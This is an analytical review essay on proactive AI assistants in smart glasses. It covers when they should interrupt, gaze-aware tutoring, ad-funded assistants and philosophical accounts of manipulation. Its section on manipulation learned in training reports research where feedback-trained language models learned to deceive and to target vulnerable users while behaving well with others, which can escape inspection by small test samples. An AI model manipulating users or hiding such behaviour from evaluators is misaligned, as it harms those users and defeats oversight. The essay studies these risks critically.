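LookOut's users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. With a pair of glasses, the operator may set them instead. An operator that added its own sales commission to B would interrupt wearers more often, even if they gained nothing.

The probabilities are also hard to get right. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how likely a user is to need help and how likely they are to accept it. The system offers help when acceptance is likely enough, and it sets a lower threshold when the need is more certain. It was tested on 233 records of people coding, writing and going about daily life. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, caught 98% of the moments when help would have been welcome, but 52% of its offers were unwanted. The new system caught 99%, and 23% of its offers were unwanted.

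Most of that improvement probably came from training, because the formula did badly when Fu and colleagues tested it without the rest of the system. A simple rule of speaking whenever the probability was above 50% produced fewer unwanted offers than the formula (28% against 32%) and caught more of the right moments (92% against 72%). They attribute the formula's poor results to poor calibration. When a calibrated system gives a probability of 70%, it is right about 70% of the time, and without calibration a precise threshold has little value.

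Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since people accept things they later regret and dismiss things they needed. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds harm to privacy and user-endorsed long-term benefits to the calculation. It treats trust, engagement and acceptance as evidence to interpret, and warns against automatically maximising them. It also requires the user's authorisation for any action, however large the expected benefit.

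An assistant on smart glasses also has to stay silent for most of the day. *MemoProAgent* (2026) describes a test that combines first-person video with a year of personal memories, most of them irrelevant. A system passes only if it gives the right message at the right time and says nothing otherwise. Strict accuracy was initially below 10%. A better method of searching the memories and deciding whether to interrupt raised it to 38% with GPT-5.3-Chat, and extra training brought another model to 42%. This fits EgoIntrospect, where the best model was only slightly better than always interrupting.

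### A reading assistant that follows the eyes

In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested whether gaze can help an assistant choose what to explain. Their 36 participants wore Aria research glasses and read two short Wikipedia passages, one on inflation and one on plate tectonics. After each passage, they discussed it with a voice assistant. The assistant had an analysis of the participant's gaze for one passage and an analysis of which parts of the text a reader was likely to find hard for the other.

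Every half second, GPT-4.1 received a picture of the page with a red dot where the participant was looking, and named the word under the dot and the sentence around it. After the participant finished reading, GPT-4.1 searched the resulting list for long looks, returns to earlier sentences and skipped passages, and suggested where the participant might need help. The assistant then raised the most likely difficulty. It was instructed to use words such as "might" and to check its guess before explaining anything.

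| Average result | Without gaze | With gaze | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled, % | 88.9 | 96.3 | Yes |
| Definitions correct, % | 77.8 | 83.3 | No |
| Concept questions correct, % | 49.1 | 51.9 | No |
| Rated accuracy of the analysis (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Rated personalisation (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Words the participant spoke | 83 | 57 | Yes |

The gain in recall is real but small, at 104 correct answers out of 108 instead of 96, with three facts to recall per passage. Scores were already high, which left little room to improve. For definitions and concepts, the study was too small to rule out either a useful gain or a loss of up to about ten percentage points. Participants did not report a larger improvement in their own understanding with the gaze-aware assistant.

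The ratings are harder to interpret because the gaze analyses included many details, such as how often someone had looked at a word and when. Many participants would have recognized from these details which analysis came from eye tracking, and the details may have made it seem more accurate than it was. When participants compared the two kinds of analysis side by side for a third passage, 23 of the 36 preferred the one based on gaze. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time. On the harder passages, the gaze analysis was also no longer rated more accurate, perhaps because both analyses picked out the same difficult terms.

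Some of the errors were systematic. The assistant took rereading as a sign of confusion, although one participant said the reread passages were "the parts I understood the best". Another participant skimmed a familiar topic, and the assistant concluded that they needed more help with it. A third looked back and forth between two terms to work out how they were connected, and the assistant offered to define each one. Danry and colleagues suspect they made this worse by telling the model to look for struggles.

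The assistant was originally meant to offer help during the reading. In early trials, it often interrupted at bad moments and frustrated readers, even when it had correctly identified the problem. Under Horvitz's rule, interrupting could be a mistake even when p was high, because explaining a term a minute later would have disrupted the reader much less. The published results therefore support using gaze to choose a topic for a conversation that will happen anyway, but they are weak evidence for an assistant that starts one.

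### Who steers the conversation

Danry and colleagues also had another AI model, GPT-5.4, classify the conversations. It classified participants as taking the lead in 67% of conversations without gaze data and 44% of those with it. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

If the difference is real, it may just reflect convenience, since a reader doesn't need to redirect an assistant that starts with the right sentence. The lower word count fits this explanation, as do participants' comments that the assistant had found the terms they were stuck on. GPT-5.4 also found signs of confusion in fewer of the conversations with gaze data, but that difference was not statistically significant.

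But people may also follow an assistant's confident opening and forget what they meant to ask. One participant was struggling to understand how tectonic plates relate to the asthenosphere, the softer layer beneath them, and doubted that eye tracking could ever detect such a problem. If the assistant opens with a word the reader happened to look at for a long time, the reader may never ask that question.

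Counting how often people steer cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to have readers write down their questions before the conversation and then count how many were answered.

### Proactive glasses in shops, museums and kitchens

Google researchers and colleagues built a headset assistant that offers help before the wearer asks. In a restaurant, it might offer to translate the menu or point out popular dishes, and the wearer can answer with a nod, a hand sign or a word. In *Sensible Agent*, Lee, Xia and colleagues (2025) had ten people from their own organisation compare it with a voice assistant that waited for questions. The scenes included cooking, shopping and visiting a museum.

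Participants rated the mental demand of the proactive assistant at 21 out of 100, compared with 65 for the other assistant. They also preferred it, by 6.0 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. It was slower, taking 28.5 seconds per exchange instead of 16.4, because people had to consider a suggestion and then confirm it, but it saved them the effort of thinking up a question. The study shows that some people like well-timed offers, but it did not test whether software can time them, because an experimenter triggered each suggestion.

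*AiGet* (2025) reports a trial of software, also called AiGet, that chose when to speak. It uses gaze to judge whether a wearer is studying something or just looking around, then offers a fact about that object or about something the wearer has missed. Eighteen people from a university used it for 40 sessions while walking, shopping, eating out or visiting exhibitions. It gave them about 54 unrequested messages per session, more than one a minute. They cancelled only 4% of the messages and rated the distraction at 2.2 out of 7.

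This is a far better reception than Danry and colleagues' early interruptions got, most likely because an interruption disturbs someone strolling round a campus less than someone halfway through a hard sentence. The participants had also agreed to test a system for learning facts, and an experimenter accompanied them. People who wore the system to work every day might be less patient.

The messages changed some purchases. One participant chose a drink he had never tried, another ordered an unfamiliar dish, and a third picked beans with fewer calories than others on the same shelf. The researchers describe the drink as suitable and the other two choices as fitting the participants' preferences or values. Even so, the purchases are small examples of the third premise, that knowing what someone is considering gives an assistant some power over what they choose.

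Shoppers vary in how much unrequested help they want. *ProAgent* (2025) reports that some users found such help unnecessary for cheap everyday goods, some felt it was promotional, and some preferred to check prices themselves. A single setting for B and C would therefore annoy many wearers even if it were right on average.

Meta's patent application *Methods for conversational interactions with an artificially intelligent assistant* (2026) describes a compromise in which the wearer can wake the assistant with a gesture or a spoken word, without asking anything. The assistant uses the camera to decide which object to help with, and in one version bases its message on a "predicted intent". Letting the wearer choose when the conversation starts avoids most unwelcome interruptions, but the assistant still chooses the subject.

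### The case for help that nobody requested

People who need help most are sometimes the least able to ask for it. Similarly, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) point out in *REMORA* that notes and reminders work only if someone notices that a piece of information matters, stops what they are doing and writes it down, which is especially hard for people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. Their system turns speech, recorded with consent, into a searchable record, so that a person can later ask, for example, how many hours to leave between doses.

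Someone who has forgotten that there was an instruction won't think to ask about it, but glasses that recognised the medicine bottle in his hand could remind him of it. If he lives alone, such a reminder might let him stay at home instead of moving into care.

Disabled people could benefit in other ways. Some people who cannot speak or use their hands already type by looking at letters on a screen, which is slow and tiring. An assistant that correctly guesses what they want could save them dozens of selections. Danry and colleagues also cite earlier work that used gaze to support reading for people with low vision.

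Unrequested help also catches mistakes that nobody would ask about. A shopper with a nut allergy has no reason to question a sauce she has bought for years, but a camera could detect a change in the ingredients. When the stakes are this high, the intervention rule favours speaking even on weak evidence. If B is 99 times C, a 1% chance of being right is enough to break even. An operator that waited until it was sure would let many people come to harm from such mistakes.

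Repeated false warnings weaken the argument because people learn to ignore warnings, which reduces B. That is a reason to save such warnings for serious dangers, but the allergy warning would still be worth having.

Most wearers have no such needs, and for them the main benefit is less effort. *The Pen* (2026) discusses the "activation tax" of phones, the time and attention it takes to start using one. This can put people off getting brief help. One of Danry and colleagues' participants said they often didn't understand something but didn't want to reach for a phone to look it up.

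### Mistakes, trust and practice

An assistant can do harm even if its operator only wants to help. The camera misses whatever happens outside its view or while the glasses are off. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes how actions out of view led one assistant, Satori, to give guidance that didn't match the user's situation. Suppose a man with memory problems takes a pill before he puts his glasses on. The assistant has no record of the dose and reminds him to take it. The wearers who gain most from reminders are the least able to notice a wrong one, so he may take a second pill.

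Correct messages can be dangerous too. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) lists some that arrive too late, block the wearer's view or interrupt an action that affects safety. A text box showing the right cooking time could keep someone carrying a pan of hot oil from seeing the floor.

Accurate details can also lead people to trust an assistant more than they should. Several of Danry and colleagues' participants felt that the assistant could "read their mind". One had wondered whether it was listing things at random, but trusted it because it was more specific than the other assistant. Yet an eye tracker can correctly record that someone looked at "asthenosphere" for three seconds while the assistant is wrong about why, so the precision of the observation is not evidence for the assistant's explanation.

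Readers could compare the assistant's guesses with their own memory of reading the passage, but wearers have no such check on facts that are new to them. AiGet's users noticed an average of 0.8 errors per session, or about 1 message in 70, but they could count only the errors they recognised. Unfamiliarity can also make people too sceptical. One user tended to distrust surprising facts because he had seen AI make errors, and he doubted, for example, that palms are more closely related to grass than to most trees. *AiGet* suggests adding a button that shows the source of such claims, which would help wearers who have time to press it.

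The slowest harm to develop would be that wearers lose practice at deciding what they want. One participant in Lee and colleagues' study praised the assistant because "I didn't even have to think to ask", and another liked picking from a list when unsure what to want. If an assistant always fills in the details a plan leaves open, a wearer could spend a whole evening without deciding much of what they do.

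But people have always delegated some of these decisions. A diner who asks the waiter to choose doesn't lose the ability to choose, and may have a better conversation as a result. The worry is more serious for children, who are still learning to plan, and for skills that improve only with effort. Danry and colleagues note that deeper learning usually depends on learners explaining and elaborating ideas themselves. An assistant that finds and resolves a difficulty leaves them less of this to do, which may be one reason recall improved in the study but understanding of concepts did not clearly improve.

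Some evidence points the other way. Of AiGet's 18 users, 16 said it made them more observant and more curious about their surroundings. One later noticed a hornbill building a nest on campus when he wasn't wearing the glasses. But nobody in that trial used the system for more than seven sessions, which is too few for users to form or lose a habit of relying on it.

*VisionClaw* (2026) describes a glasses assistant that still waits for a spoken request, and lists the long-term effect of proactive help on agency and decision-making as an open question. Researchers could study this effect by giving some people a proactive assistant for several months and others one that only answers questions. They could then take both assistants away and ask everyone to plan a week's meals or a day in an unfamiliar city.

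## When anticipation becomes manipulation

An assistant that detects when a wearer is undecided could use that moment to help her or to sell her something. Critics call the second use manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and which assistants deserve the criticism depends on the definition.

### Five kinds of influence

Suppose a shopper wearing AI glasses is choosing between two bottles of olive oil, one for $8 and one for $14. Her assistant could influence the choice in several ways.

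- It informs her if it reads out the prices and leaves the rest to her.
- It persuades her if it offers a reason she can weigh, such as that the dearer oil tastes better in salads.
- It nudges her if it changes how the options appear without removing either, for example by naming the $14 bottle first.
- It manipulates her if it gets round her judgement, for example by inventing a shortage so that she hurries.
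- It coerces her if it leaves her only one acceptable option, for example by blocking her only means of payment unless she takes the $14 bottle.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of coercion, in which a person has only one acceptable option. A coerced person can still reason well, because she sees that option and takes it, whereas manipulation interferes with a person's reasoning.

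The boundaries between the items on the list are not always clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) says that nutrition labels inform people but may also lead them to choose food for health instead of taste. It also cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. People can also manipulate with true statements, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of someone who tells you about real plane crashes to keep you off a plane.

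Defenders of nudges reply that some framing is unavoidable, since an assistant that names two bottles has to name one first. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a packed subway train who can't avoid bumping into people, but still has no excuse for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, having to name one bottle first doesn't excuse secretly selling the first place to the highest bidder.

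### Three accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On their account, manipulation threatens a person's control over her own choices because she can neither resist nor consent to an influence she doesn't know about. The definition fits nagging and guilt trips less well. An assistant that asked "Are you sure?" every time the shopper picked up the cheaper bottle would hide nothing, yet many people would call it manipulative. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide that either.

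Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. An assistant that kept drawing the shopper's attention to the pretty bottle, knowing that she only wanted oil for frying, would be manipulating her even if she could see what it was doing. Noggle judges the attempt by the manipulator's own view of those standards, so a salesman who makes a false claim is not manipulative if he believes it. Other philosophers use objective standards.

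In 2025 Noggle widened his account of manipulation to include pressure that makes people act against their own judgement. It now covers a shopper who has resolved not to buy a cake but gives in after repeated reminders of how good it looks, even if she has no false beliefs about the cake.

Carroll and colleagues wanted to describe manipulation by software, including manipulation that its designers never intended. They use four concepts:

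- Incentive: whether changing the person would raise the system's score in training.
- Intent: whether the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve its objective.
- Covertness: how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: in one version, whether she would have been better off if the system had not acted.

A researcher could look for "intent" in a system by changing which remarks lead to sales and checking whether the system changes its remarks to match. The word "intent" here doesn't imply that software has a mind.

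Carroll and colleagues do not settle on one definition of manipulation, because each concept involved raises difficulties. To measure harm, a researcher has to estimate how the person would have changed without the system. To measure covertness, the researcher has to decide whether the person needs to know that a system is operating, how it chooses its remarks or how its makers trained it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies this framework, treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

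### One shopper, three reasons for speaking

The shopper looks from one bottle of oil to the other and back again, and her glasses detect the hesitation. A standard model of choice suggests why a seller would want to speak at that moment. In this model, the probability that she buys the $14 bottle is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is how much more the bottle appeals to her than the alternative. A remark that adds 0.5 to x raises a 50% chance of buying to 62%. The same remark raises a 95% chance only to 97%, and a 5% chance to 8%. If real shoppers behave roughly like this, a remark does most to someone who is evenly split.

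In the budget version of the case, the shopper has asked her assistant to keep the weekly shop under $80, and it tells her that the $8 oil will keep her within that budget. In the advertiser version, the maker of the $14 oil pays the operator for each bottle sold. The assistant truthfully tells her that the $14 oil won a taste award but doesn't mention the payment. In the training version, no advertiser is involved, but the operator trained the assistant to increase purchases. The assistant learned that hesitating shoppers often buy the more expensive product when they hear about an award, so it tells her about the award in this version too.

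| | Budget version | Advertiser version | Training version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, if she knows why it spoke | Yes | Hidden, but nobody intended it |
| Noggle's 1996 account | No | Yes, if the operator wants the remark to seem impartial | Unclear, since nobody made an attempt |
| Incentive to influence her | Depends on the training | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the assistant adapts to what works |
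| Covertness | Low | High | Very high, since even the operator is unaware |
| Harm | None by her own standard | $6 more than she needed to spend | $6 more than she needed to spend |

In the budget version, the assistant times its remark well and intends it to influence her, but she chose the goal. She may not know that her eye movements triggered the remark, and she could object to that on privacy grounds even though the remark didn't manipulate her.

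She would have a stronger complaint if the assistant had kept her within budget by falsely saying that the $14 oil was unsafe. Manipulating someone is still manipulation when it is for their own good. The encyclopedia discusses a man who manipulates a woman to stop her from returning to an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but it would have been better to find an honest way.

The advertiser version is harder for Noggle's account than for the hidden-influence account. If the operator believes that the award is good evidence of quality, the remark gives the shopper a true belief about something relevant. But she would probably give the remark less weight if she knew who had paid for it, so the operator's silence leaves her with a false belief about whose interests the assistant is serving. Disclosing the sponsorship would correct that belief, but part of the influence would remain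 hidden if the disclosure didn't mention that the assistant had waited for her to hesitate.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues quote it, requires someone to influence the target intentionally. By this definition, nobody manipulated her in the training version, because nobody intended to influence her, even though she heard the same words and spent the same $6. This seems wrong, because an operator could avoid blame by never checking what its assistant had learned. Michael Klenk's account handles the case better because he regards manipulation as careless influence, which means using a method without regard for whether it reveals good reasons to the target. An operator that rewards purchases without examining how its assistant gets them fits that description.

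### Rosenberg's feedback loop

A single remark about an award gives the assistant one chance to influence the shopper. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, focuses on a system that makes many attempts and adjusts each one to the wearer's last reaction. He compares it to a thermostat, which measures a house's temperature and turns the heating on or off to reach a target. In his comparison, the wearer is the house, the device's sensors are the thermometer, and a sponsor sets the target, such as the purchase of a particular car.

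His main example is a man in a coffeehouse who wants a new car and is wearing augmented-reality glasses. While he looks away, the system adds a simulated couple to the next table, whom he takes for real customers. They start chatting about a car they have bought. They go on to talk about performance if he becomes more attentive when they mention the engine, and they drop the sound system if his attention fades when they mention it.

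The argument has five premises:

1. The device can measure a wearer's reactions as they happen.
2. It can change what the wearer sees or hears in response.
3. Someone will pay for it to pursue a goal that the wearer did not choose.
4. Repeated adjustment makes this influence far more effective than ordinary advertising.
5. The wearer is badly placed to resist, because he cannot read the system as well as it can read him.

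Current sensors only partly support the first premise, since the glasses in Jammot and colleagues' experiment often misidentified emotions. Rosenberg also suggests that a wearer's pupils might contract at a provocative remark, but emotional arousal tends to widen them.

A loop can work with poor measurements if it collects enough of them. Suppose a system is choosing between two sales pitches, and each reading of the wearer's reactions identifies the more effective one 60% of the time. If the system takes 25 independent readings and goes with the majority, it will choose the more effective pitch about 85% of the time. Real readings would share some errors, as the guesses about Beat Saber players' ages did, so the improvement would be smaller. Collecting the readings would also take time, but an assistant that someone wears every day could gather them gradually.

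The second premise is true of headsets, which can place virtual objects in a room. Most everyday glasses have no display or only a small one, and Rosenberg distinguishes glasses that annotate the view from those that alter what the wearer takes to be real. Everyday glasses could still run the loop through speech. The wearer would at least know that the assistant was talking, but might not know that a sponsor had chosen its goal.

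The fourth premise is the weakest. Heating reliably warms a house, but a sales pitch may have no effect or put the customer off, so the thermostat comparison assumes an effect that needs evidence. Rosenberg supports it with scenarios rather than an experiment comparing an adaptive pitch with a fixed one. Michael Phillips, in a 1997 review described in the encyclopedia, also concluded from a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power over consumers. However, he wrote long before conversational advertisements existed, and experiments on gaze and choice test the premise more directly.

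For the fifth premise, Rosenberg lists seven advantages that an AI agent would have over the person it talks to. Several are not unique to AI, since a car dealer can also fake enthusiasm and remember what a regular customer likes. One that seems new is that a platform could appear as a waiter, a trainer and a stranger on the same day while keeping a single record of which tactics work on the wearer. The wearer would have little chance to learn the platform's habits, because he would think he had met three different characters.

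Advertisers already know a great deal about people from searches, purchases and location, but most of that information concerns what people did earlier. The loop also captures how shoppers react to a remark while they are still deciding. A seller could use those reactions to find the shoppers who are evenly split, on whom a push has the most effect. This might add little to ordinary targeting, and experiments are needed to measure how much.

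People can also resist influence, but only if they notice it. They ignore advertisements, and readers in Danry and colleagues' early trials soon became frustrated with an assistant that interrupted them. The simulated couple, however, is there to keep the man from noticing. A seller can also leave sceptical wearers alone and concentrate on the rest.

A better objection is that trust is worth more than one sale. If a hidden push earns an operator g, and the wearer's discovery of it would cost the operator L, the push is profitable when

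g > dL

where d is the probability of discovery. With a gain of 50 cents and a loss of $100 in future profit from that wearer, it pays as long as fewer than 1 push in 200 comes to light. This gives operators a strong reason to avoid crude tactics and a weaker one to avoid well-hidden ones. The calculation changes if one discovery becomes a public scandal. If 10,000 wearers left, the loss would be $1 million, and the push would pay only if the chance of discovery were below 1 in 2 million. Trust therefore protects wearers best when journalists and researchers can find out what assistants are doing.

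Rosenberg wants regulators to ban real-time loops in which AI agents try to maximise their persuasive effect on a person. Such a ban would need careful wording, because a good tutor also watches a student's reactions and adjusts. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that orders maths exercises to improve learning, which would be useless if it weren't meant to change what students believe. The tutor and the simulated couple can use the same loop, but they differ in who chose the goal and whether the person knows about it.

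### What operators earn from intentions

Rosenberg's third premise, that someone will pay, is the best documented. Meta, the largest seller of AI glasses, makes most of its money from advertising. Meta (2025) announced in October that from 16 December it would use people's voice and text conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and certain other subjects to show people advertisements.

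Storyboard18's *Meta to use AI chats to power ads, starting December 16* (2025) reports that the change applied in most regions, but not in the UK, the EU or South Korea, and that people could not opt out, although they could still adjust their advertising preferences.

Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would also use conversations through the microphones on its Ray-Ban glasses as advertising signals. If the shopper asks her glasses which olive oil is better, Meta can use the question to choose advertisements for her. Meta's announcement doesn't mention camera pictures or gaze, so it isn't evidence that the company uses either for advertising.

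Facebook's privacy policy changed in the same month. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that the new version covers people's prompts, the AI's responses, the actions people request and the feedback they give. The new version also dropped the details of what information Facebook uses to choose advertisements. Under the hidden-influence account, this omission matters because people who don't know why they are seeing an advertisement have less chance to discount it.

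In September 2026, Meta said it would stop training its AI on visual data from the glasses of people who opt out, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*. This opt-out is about training and doesn't settle how Meta may use the pictures for advertising.

ChatGPT is a better guide to how much an operator can earn from advertisements in an assistant. OpenAI began testing them on 9 February with adults in the US who used its free tier or its Go subscription (OpenAI, 2026). The advertisements reached annualised revenue of $1 billion in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

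The system depends on inferring what people want. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets a user's intent over several turns of conversation, and auctions for the advertising space. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* offers businesses the chance to reach people "as they explore, compare and decide what to buy". The shopper with two bottles in front of her is also deciding what to buy, but ChatGPT's users describe their choice in words, while her glasses would have to detect it.

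OpenAI has set limits on this business. It says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see people's conversations. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* reports that the company also promised not to optimise for engagement, and that users can dismiss an advertisement or ask why they are seeing it. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), further checks help keep advertisements out of conversations in which the user is emotionally vulnerable. An assistant that followed these rules could show a labelled advertisement for the $14 oil after its answer, but could not include a paid recommendation in the answer, as happens in the advertiser version.

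Users can see the label on an advertisement but can't check whether money affected the answer above it, so they have to take much of this on trust. This point comes from *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*, an anonymous page on chatgptads-info.pages.dev and therefore a weak source. The page also reports that Perplexity, a rival AI search company, gave up advertising in February 2026 and presented the decision as a matter of trust. If so, at least one operator has treated users' trust as worth more than advertising revenue.

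Two later additions bring ChatGPT's advertising closer to the loop Rosenberg describes. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes these as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. Such an agent could adapt its pitch to each reply. Unlike the man in the coffeehouse, its users have chosen to talk to it and know it belongs to an advertiser.

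OpenAI has also made it easier for advertisers to report what people did after seeing an advertisement, and it is exploring experiments that compare different areas to find out which purchases the advertisements caused. Honest advertisers need these figures to avoid wasting money. But an operator could also train an assistant on records of what people bought, and the assistant might then learn to sell in ways that nobody planned.

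### Manipulation learned in training

Carroll and colleagues describe several ways a system could come to manipulate people. A language model can copy manipulative behaviour from the human writing it learns from. Training that rewards a person's approval, clicks or purchases can also reward manipulation directly, because a system can often increase these by influencing the person instead of serving them better. Training for results over weeks or months adds to the risk, because a system might get someone addicted over hundreds of messages, though it couldn't with one.

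Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether rewarding approval has this effect. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and rewarded language models for positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others. More safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad responses during training, helped in some cases but backfired in others.

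The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would fall for the same tactics. It supports the training version of the shopper case, since nobody told the models to manipulate anyone. It also weakens the objection that people resist manipulation, because the models could do well without winning over the 98% of users who were not vulnerable.

Manipulation that targets only vulnerable users is hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable and an inspector tests an assistant with 50 randomly chosen users, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that the sample includes no vulnerable users. The assistant would then behave well in every test. Even with one vulnerable user in the sample, average scores would barely change, so the inspector would need to read individual conversations or recruit people who are easy to influence.

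Williams and Carroll's models could identify vulnerable users only from text. An assistant in glasses would also have the wearer's surroundings, voice and movements, and it would detect within seconds whether she had put the bottle in her basket. Williams and Carroll did not test such signals, but if a system can pick out 2% of users from their messages, video might make the task easier.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a study in which Shen and colleagues had AI agents with hidden incentives give people everyday advice. The conversations measurably changed what people believed in the short term. The study is evidence that an agent's hidden aim can affect people, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an aim, because these agents already had one. A short-term change in belief may also fade before it affects a purchase.

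Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what kind of influence they want. A social media company could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month and adjust its recommendations accordingly. It could also ask them later whether they approve of how they have changed. The operator of a pair of glasses could ask similar questions about spending. In the choice-blindness experiments, people sometimes defended choices they had never made, which is a reason to rely more on the answers they give in advance. Operators would also have to act on answers that cost them money, such as a shopper's wish to hear nothing about products while she is deciding.

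## Whether knowing where someone looks can change what they choose

Rosenberg's argument assumes that a system that adapts to a person's reactions can influence them more than a fixed advertisement can. Psychologists have tested a simple version of this, in which the system controls only when the person has to choose.

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (2015), Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues asked people moral questions while an eye tracker followed their gaze. A participant heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers side by side, such as "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". Before each trial, the computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target. Once the participant had looked at the target for a total of 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for 250, the computer removed both answers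 and prompted the participant to choose. If the participant hadn't met both viewing times within three seconds, the prompt appeared anyway.

The first 20 people tested under this rule chose the target in 58.2% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Another 21 people, who could also answer before the prompt, chose it in 55.4% of the trials in which they waited. In interviews afterwards, nobody said they had noticed that their own eyes controlled the timing. Pärnamets and colleagues suggest that someone could use portable eyewear to time interventions on shoppers in the same way.

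### The trials that went missing

Those percentages exclude trials that reached the three-second limit. Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley argued in 2018 that excluding them could produce the whole effect. Someone with a firm opinion may barely glance at the answer they reject, so if the computer has picked that answer as the target, the trial times out and is excluded. If the computer has picked the answer they favour, the trial stays in and counts as a success.

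Suppose people have a strong prior preference in 20 out of 100 trials. In 10 of these, the target is the answer they dislike, so the trial times out and the researchers drop it. In the other 10, the target is the answer they already prefer, so they choose it. In the remaining 80 trials, they choose the target half the time. People then choose the target in 50 of the 90 trials kept, or 55.6%, although the timing has influenced nobody.

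When Newell and Le Pelley ran their own version and kept every trial, the prompt did not affect moral choices. It affected judgements about which of two pictures had more dots, but only when the numbers were almost equal.

Pärnamets and colleagues had also reported their results with the timed-out trials included. The target's share fell to 53.8% in the first test and 53.3% in the second, both still statistically significant. These figures are better because the computer picks the target at random, so people's existing opinions favour it about half the time, and only luck or the timing can move its share across all trials away from 50%.

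The 53.8% slightly understates the effect the prompt can have, because it includes the 16% of trials in which the gaze rule never triggered the prompt. If the timing changed nothing in those trials, it added about 4.5 percentage points in the others (3.8 / 0.842), a little over half of the 8.2 points in the original headline result.

Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, suspected that Newell and Le Pelley had found no moral effect because they reused the original questions in a different country, where people may have had firmer views on them. Spivey had worked on the 2015 study. They surveyed students in advance and kept 36 moral questions on which opinion split roughly in half. They then ran the experiment on 56 students, who chose the target in 62.7% of trials excluding time-outs and 52.3% including them. The 52.3% was significant in a simple statistical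 test, but not in a stricter one that allowed for differences between people and between questions.

The same experiment illustrates Newell and Le Pelley's point well. It included yes-or-no filler questions, such as whether bacteria can live in boiling water. People don't need to look at the words "yes" and "no" for long, and about 65% of these trials timed out. In the trials that didn't time out, students chose the target 65.7% of the time, which looks like a larger effect than the one on moral questions. Across all the filler trials, they chose it 49% of the time.

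Letting people answer early causes a similar problem. Wang and Liu (2021), in *Can longer gaze duration determine risky investment decisions?*, had 42 students choose between investments with different payoffs and chances of success. In 22% of trials, students answered before the prompt appeared, and they chose the target in only 36% of those trials. Selection would produce this result, since students who had mostly looked at the target would probably have triggered the prompt already. The target's share was 54.1% without the early answers and 51.1% with them, the latter on the border of statistical significance.

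The table compares how often people chose the target in these experiments.

| Type of choice | People | Some trials left out, % | All trials, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, 2015, first test | 20 | 58.2 | 53.8 |
| Moral questions, 2015, second test | 21 | 55.4 | 53.3 |
| Moral questions, 2020 | 56 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions, 2020 | 56 | 65.7 | 49.0 |
| Investments, 2021 | 42 | 54.1 | 51.1 |

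### Why looking might tip a choice

The usual explanation for such effects is the attentional drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person looks back and forth between two options while evidence for each builds up, and the option they are looking at counts for more. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, tested the model on hungry people choosing between snacks.

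In the model, a running total *V* starts at zero. If it reaches +1 the person takes the left snack, and if it reaches −1 the person takes the right one. Each millisecond it changes by an amount that depends on where the person is looking:

looking left: change in V = d(r_left − θ r_right) + ε

looking right: change in V = d(θ r_left − r_right) + ε

Here *r* is how much the person likes each snack, *d* sets the speed, and ε is random noise. The key term, θ, ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much the snack out of view still counts. If θ is 1, where the person looks makes no difference, and if it is 0, the snack out of view does not count at all.

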